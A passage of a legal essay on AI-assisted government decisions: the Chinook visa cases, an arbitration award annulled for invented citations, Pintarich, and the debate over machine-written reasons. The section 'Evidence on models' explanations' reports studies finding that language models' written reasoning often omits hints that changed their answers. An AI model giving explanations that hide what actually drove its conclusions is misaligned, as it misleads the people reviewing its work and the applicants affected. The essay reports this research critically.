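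The Federal Court had rejected a similar challenge on broader grounds in Haghshenas (2023). The visa office in Ankara had refused a man a work permit, and he argued that Chinook had in effect made the decision. In the passage CILA quotes, Justice Brown agreed that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" but found that an officer had made it. He considered the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant because the court's task was to decide whether the decision was reasonable and fair, and he wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

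His description of Chinook rested on little information. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it. His conclusion was also too broad if it meant that a tool could never matter. In Khosravi, decided a few months later, Justice Grammond warned that a refusal might well be unreasonable if software gave the officer a "truncated vision" of the application. Around the same time, in Raja, another judge rejected a challenge because the applicant had no evidence linking Chinook to any unfairness in his own case.

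The Mehrara judgment is closer to Raja and Khosravi than to the broad language of Haghshenas. Battista found no established connection between the software and the error in front of him, but he did not treat software as irrelevant in principle.

Later applicants' arguments about Chinook have also failed. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two of their cases. In Espinosa Cotacachi (2024), a woman pointed out that the officer had refused her and her relatives quickly and in similar words. The court replied that different reasons would have been more troubling, because the family had submitted the same supporting documents. It also found that her concerns about Chinook were speculation rather than "clear evidence". In Pjetracaj (2025), the court again required "clear evidence", although nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook. The article suggests that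 a new standard of proof may be developing, but "clear evidence" may just be a firmer wording of what the judge in Raja had already required.

*Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), like Mehrara's case, was decided on the applicant's evidence rather than on Chinook. Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, a Mexican with two university degrees who worked in logistics, wanted to take a college diploma in personal fitness training. The officer saw no clear career path and refused her. The officer's reasons and the note about Chinook bore the same time stamp, but Justice Grammond held that this did not show how long the officer had spent on the file. He upheld the refusal because Juárez Lopez had explained her plans only vaguely. She had written of a growing passion for fitness and a plan to open a fitness centre with her father, while Mehrara had set out her experience and the skills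 she needed.

In *AI and accountability* (July 2026), Karas still called Haghshenas the leading authority. The survey by Karas and Asadi later that month discussed no Chinook ruling more recent than Mehrara's.

### Evidence of misuse, and how to get it

Daly's rule seems circular. An applicant needs some sign that officials misused a tool before a court will order disclosure, but the sign may exist only in the material she wants disclosed. Karas describes the same problem with the burden of proof, since applicants must show how technology affected a decision but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

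An applicant who cannot see the software still has some options. Mehrara's lawyer was able to cross-examine the officer, and Battista admitted Tao's 1,105-page affidavit, although he ignored the parts that were legal argument. He also wrote that if a motion for documents produced nothing, the court should consider the gap when deciding whether the refusal was justified. According to Canadian Lawyer, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in 2026 that a request for material that was never before the decision-maker requires "an air of reality" to an allegation of maladministration, supported by tangible evidence, which may be circumstantial. That should be easier to show than the "clear evidence" an applicant needs to win, though a bare suspicion about software will not be enough.

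In *Fair Process*, his master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, Tao (2025) asks how anyone can challenge a decision without a record of how officials made it. He is not a neutral observer of the Mehrara case, but many of his objections are practical and do not depend on his view of it. An applicant has 15 days to seek judicial review of an immigration decision made inside Canada and 60 days for one made abroad. She normally learns nothing about triage or the software's role from the initial reasons she receives. Access-to-information requests are slow, and the department redacts much of what it releases. The government can also end a promising case by offering to reopen the file, which most applicants accept, so the court never rules on the software.

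Tao also questions why the refugee in Ali could demand disclosure while a visa applicant has to put together her own account of how the department's systems work. The visa applicant has less at stake, but that does not make her task easier.

The best reply is that she may not need to know about the software. If Chinook hides a study plan from an officer, the officer's reasons will probably not address it, and a court can set the refusal aside, as it did for Mehrara. A court can do this even when the source of an error is unknown. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that in November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a refugee decision partly because the adjudicator had quoted a ruling that did not exist. The judge found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from. Nobody raised artificial intelligence in the case, and the refugee's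 lawyer suspected carelessness.

As with visa triage, this reply does not help if a misleading risk flag makes an officer more suspicious and she then writes plausible reasons. Winning on review may not help an applicant for long either, because Tao describes cases in which the department reconsidered an application and refused it again, sometimes with better reasons and increasingly with the same boilerplate.

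Daly concludes that judicial review is not the best place to learn how government uses technology, and he advises sceptics to turn to access-to-information requests and statutory reform. Requests can produce documents about a system's design, as when a lawyer obtained the department's chart of how it sorts visa applications by complexity. But they cannot recover a spreadsheet that the department deleted the same day. Tao also supports statutory reform and wants Parliament to write procedural protections into the immigration statute. Even a narrow rule requiring the department to keep Chinook's output until the deadline for judicial review had passed would preserve records that an applicant could seek through a Rule 17 motion.

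## Reasons written by generative AI: the ARIHQ case

Chinook gives officers ready-made phrases for a refusal. Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT or Claude that composes text on request, can write the whole decision. This changes the problem Daly described in 2019, because it can supply the written justification that a bare score lacks.

Daly discussed the possibility in a paper on AI and administrative tribunals, the specialised bodies that decide many disputes between people and government. In *New Paper*, a 2024 post on Administrative Law Matters, he calls the paper "fairly optimistic". He thinks tribunals may be an unusually good place to experiment because they have existed since the nineteenth century to make decisions more efficiently and effectively. He lists five uses, from least to most audacious: communicating with the public, assigning cases to members, triaging files,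 drafting decisions and, conceivably, making them. He still has reservations about AI in daily administration and wants a careful analysis of the context before each use.

The visa cases suggest that triage may belong higher on this list. Unlike drafting a decision, triage can affect the result without leaving a judge anything to read.

By May 2026, Daly was "increasingly bullish" about generative AI. In *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a post on Administrative Law Matters, he repeats his suggestion that it could help officials give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than they could write alone. This is plausible, because a tired officer may overlook one of an applicant's arguments, while a model could list them all and check the draft against the list. But Daly had also warned that a lazy decision-maker might let the software decide, and his post is about an arbitrator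 who appears to have done so.

### An award supported by invented law

The Centre de Santé Osman provides housing for adults under contract with Quebec's public health system. It claimed about $1.2 million for a period before its first resident arrived, when it had places available but received no payment. The health authority refused the claim in 2021. Osman's association, ARIHQ, gave formal notice of the dispute in August 2024, although the governing agreement allowed 90 days. The case went to Michel Jeanniot, one of ten arbitrators listed in the agreement. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as late.

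Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan found that the arbitrator had supported his legal analysis with an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The references for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited the nonexistent award on a deadline set by contract. A real decision with a similar reference did involve a 30-day deadline, but one set by the Labour Code.

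Language models are known to invent sources in this way, an error usually called hallucination. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan needed proof only on the balance of probabilities, and he inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

This was a private arbitration, not a statutory decision reviewed under Vavilov. A Quebec court can annul an award only on a few listed grounds, and it may not consider whether the arbitrator's reasoning was correct or even reasonable. Sheehan therefore rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public order, noting that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract requiring notice within 120 days. The arbitrator may well have reached a defensible result, and he could have cited real authority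 for it. Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, under which the parties could expect the arbitrator they had chosen to decide the case himself.

Sheehan thought this included writing the reasons. An arbitrator who delegates the writing loses a check on his own first impression. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects his opinion alone. He may still use clerks, researchers, translators and lawyers' notes if he remains responsible for the text. The health authority relied on the Federal Court's Chinook rulings, but Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

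Daly calls this a basic sub-delegation issue because the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT. He is right about the principle, although the evidence left some doubt about what the arbitrator had delegated. The arbitrator might have asked a model whether the claim was late and adopted its answer, or he might have decided at the hearing and asked only for supporting cases. On Sheehan's approach the difference may not matter much, because the arbitrator had failed to check the reasoning either way. It would matter more to a court that treated drafting as separate from deciding.

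An invented citation will not always invalidate an award. Sheehan would consider the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and its effect on the result. An award might stand if the arbitrator had made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. Here the invented sources were the arbitrator's only legal support, and proper research might have changed his mind.

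Sheehan left open what would happen on judicial review, where a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a procedural breach. ARIHQ therefore does not settle how a court would treat a benefits officer who did the same thing. She too would need legal authority to delegate her decision, and she would struggle to justify a refusal based on nonexistent cases. It is much less clear what a court would do if her machine-written reasons contained no mistakes.

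### Daly's roadmap for reviewing AI-written reasons

Daly sees the judgment as a roadmap for later cases. A court would first check the decision for hallucinations or other signs of generative AI. If it found any, it might be justified in lifting deliberative secrecy and requiring the decision-maker to explain how he had used the software, and perhaps to disclose his prompts. The court could then decide whether he had made the decision himself.

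Sheehan treated deliberative secrecy as one of the arbitrator's duties and did not order the disclosure of prompts. Daly's extension is still sensible, because prompts could resolve the doubt about what the arbitrator delegated. A request to draft reasons for dismissing a late claim would suggest that he had already decided, unlike a request to say who should win. The same approach would have allowed the judge in the refugee case to ask the adjudicator where the phantom quotation came from.

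The roadmap depends heavily on visible mistakes. A decision-maker who checks every citation but never reconsiders the model's conclusion may leave no sign of it. A mistake can also come from someone other than the decision-maker. Daly notes that decision-makers may lawfully incorporate a party's submissions into their reasons, so a case invented by a lawyer's software could end up in a decision whose author had never used AI.

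Daly suggests that tribunals could ban generative AI and have members write on computers that cannot access it, or could provide an internal system that watermarks machine-written text. According to the *President's speech*, Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal bars its non-judicial members from using generative AI for guidance on the outcome, to produce any part of their reasons, or for feedback on them. In Canada, Sara Blake responded to ARIHQ with similar advice in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026). Daly is more relaxed, and ended his own post with Claude's favourable comments on the draft. The Australian code would not allow a tribunal member to get that kind of help with reasons.

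A watermark would probably help a reviewing court more than a ban would, since a member who broke the ban would have good reason to hide it. But the watermark would prove only that a model wrote the passage, not that the member had failed to think about it.

### When a machine's output counts as a decision

The rule against sub-delegation assumes that someone has made a decision. An Australian tax case raised the question of whether a decision had been made at all.

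Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this sum as including estimated interest. The official did not read the letter before it was sent. Pintarich relied on it to borrow from his bank and paid on time, but the tax office later refused to waive more than a small part of the interest.

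In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges who heard the case read the letter as accepting the payment in full settlement. Two still held that the official had not decided to waive the interest. A decision required both a conclusion on the request and an outward act, and the official had reached no conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented because the official had the authority to decide and had caused the letter to be sent, and nothing in it would have warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when software can decide without human thought.

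*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, and calls this a missed opportunity. The majority had thought such errors would probably be rare. Huggins doubts this and cites a count of 29 federal provisions that expressly authorise computers to make decisions. *Deliberation and automation* also uses the case to argue for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

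The majority's test could help someone refused by software, because she could argue that nobody had yet decided her claim, but it could be disastrous for someone software had approved. Canadian courts do not have to follow the test, and the majority accepted that its general statement might not suit every issue. Kerr's view seems better for people who need to rely on official letters. It would also let a court treat the output as a decision and then ask whether the right person had made it.

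### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

Robert Diab defends machine-made decisions in *Vavilov and Generative AI* (2025), an article in the Alberta Law Review. He points to experiments in which language models, given the parties' submissions and the relevant law, produced persuasive and legally grounded reasons, contrary to earlier writers' assumption that AI could not give reasons. He answers the objection that such a decision remains unreasonable because its true basis is an opaque technical process by arguing that, under Vavilov, the question is whether the stated reasons are cogent, not how they were generated. On his view, a machine's decision can be reasonable if its reasons meet the standard for human officials.

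Reasons-first review gives Daly considerable support, since a judge does not test whether an officer's reasons truthfully describe the officer's thoughts. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* describes the related universal inscrutability argument, that human brains are as inaccessible as opaque models. Critics respond that people, unlike these models, can at least base their explanations on their motivations.

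The case law also gives Diab's opponents some support. Under Vavilov, a justifiable outcome cannot stand if it was reached on an improper basis. Commercial Litigation Blog's *Words, words, words are not enough to constitute reasons* explains that in Cavendish Farms, the Alberta Court of Appeal required reasons to disclose a rational chain of analysis that led to the result. If "led to" means "caused", a plausible argument written to fit a score is not enough. But the court was criticising officials who gave too little analysis, so the phrase may not support that reading.

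Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a machine that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would rely on correlations in legal texts, not on the rationales that a valid decision requires. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, makes a similar objection and adds that a legal opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. He also thinks a model cannot be compared with a human clerk because it merely predicts the next word. This seems to be his weaker argument, since a judge can check whether a paragraph applies the law correctly to the evidence without knowing how its author produced it.

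Pasquale's better point is that the responsible official must consider the core arguments herself, though he accepts that nobody can read every page of every file. If she does not, good reasons from a clerk or a language model cannot make up for it. In Tickner v Chapman, an Australian minister had to consider submissions about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary of important ones. The court held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them.

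Pasquale applies this to Nevada's plan to use a Google service in contested unemployment claims. The software would read the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend a result and supply an analysis, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation. A referee who disagreed would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy, so an overworked referee would have an obvious reason to agree. A mistake of fact might then be hard to correct, because a court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own.

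Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, discuss a system in which software scores a claim and a chatbot then writes an opinion justifying the score. In their hypothetical, a claimant needs 100 points for a disability benefit. She might lose 50 points for being able to walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can walk only 300 feet. People can follow that rule, but a learned model might add exceptions to the exceptions until nobody could follow the scoring. The chatbot would then imitate explanations from similar past cases. Pasquale and Malgieri oppose using the chatbot to justify decisions, but would allow scoring without written reasons to speed up urgent approvals.

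Diab and Pasquale partly address different legal questions. Diab may well be right that a court could find machine-written reasons reasonable, but that would not establish that the appointed decision-maker had considered the case, which is the requirement Pasquale cares about most.

### Evidence on models' explanations

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged this. On average, it did so only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

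In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions without planted hints. For example, they asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer both times, with a plausible argument for each. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's results in the two studies are compatible, since a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave something that influenced its answer out of its explanation.

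Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested reasons for government decisions. The Anthropic result is still worrying for artificial administration because a risk flag in a benefits file could work like the hint, changing the recommendation without appearing in a well-argued draft.

It would help if engineers could trace a flag's influence inside the model. They cannot yet fully explain how a language model arrives at a particular answer, so a court could not expect an expert witness to do so.

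### One refusal in three versions

In a hypothetical case, a former warehouse worker applies for a disability benefit for people who cannot do any regular work. Her doctor writes that she cannot sit for more than 20 minutes. A month later, an occupational therapist tests her and reports that she sat comfortably for an hour. The statute requires a benefits officer to decide the claim and give reasons, and does not authorise automated decisions.

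The agency's software scores the woman's claim 82 out of 100 for the risk that it is unfounded, and automatically refuses it because the score is above 75. The refusal letter contains only the score and the result. The refusal fails the sub-delegation test because no officer has considered the claim. On the Pintarich majority's approach, she could even argue that nobody has decided it. The reasons also fail because they ignore her doctor's letter. McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to ‘Reasons First’* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Appeal has confirmed the general rule against later explanations, so an engineer's affidavit could not easily repair the reasons in court.

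Suppose an officer reads the file and prefers the therapist's report to the doctor's estimate because the report is more recent and records an actual test. She concludes that the woman could do desk work. She gives a language model her conclusion and grounds, asks for a draft, and corrects it against the file. The final letter explains why she did not accept the doctor's estimate. She has probably not sub-delegated anything, since ARIHQ allows assistance when the decision-maker remains responsible for the text. A court that strictly applied Sheehan's remarks about writing might be less willing to accept this. The reasons respond to the main evidence and could well be reasonable. If the model had added a new ground and she had missed it, the letter would include a reason that was not hers.

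**A machine decision that a human signs.** The model reads the file, recommends refusal and produces the same letter, which the officer signs without opening the medical evidence. On Diab's view, the reasons could pass here too, because the wording is identical. The decision should still fail for sub-delegation, since the officer has adopted a conclusion without considering the claim. This would be difficult to prove, because the letter contains no invented case or other sign that would lead a court to ask for the officer's prompts. Mondaq expects proof of improper delegation to require a complex analysis of how the decision-maker used the software.

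The agency could make the difference visible by requiring the officer to record her conclusion and main grounds before seeing a draft. The woman could then ask for that record if she had reason to suspect that nobody had read her file.
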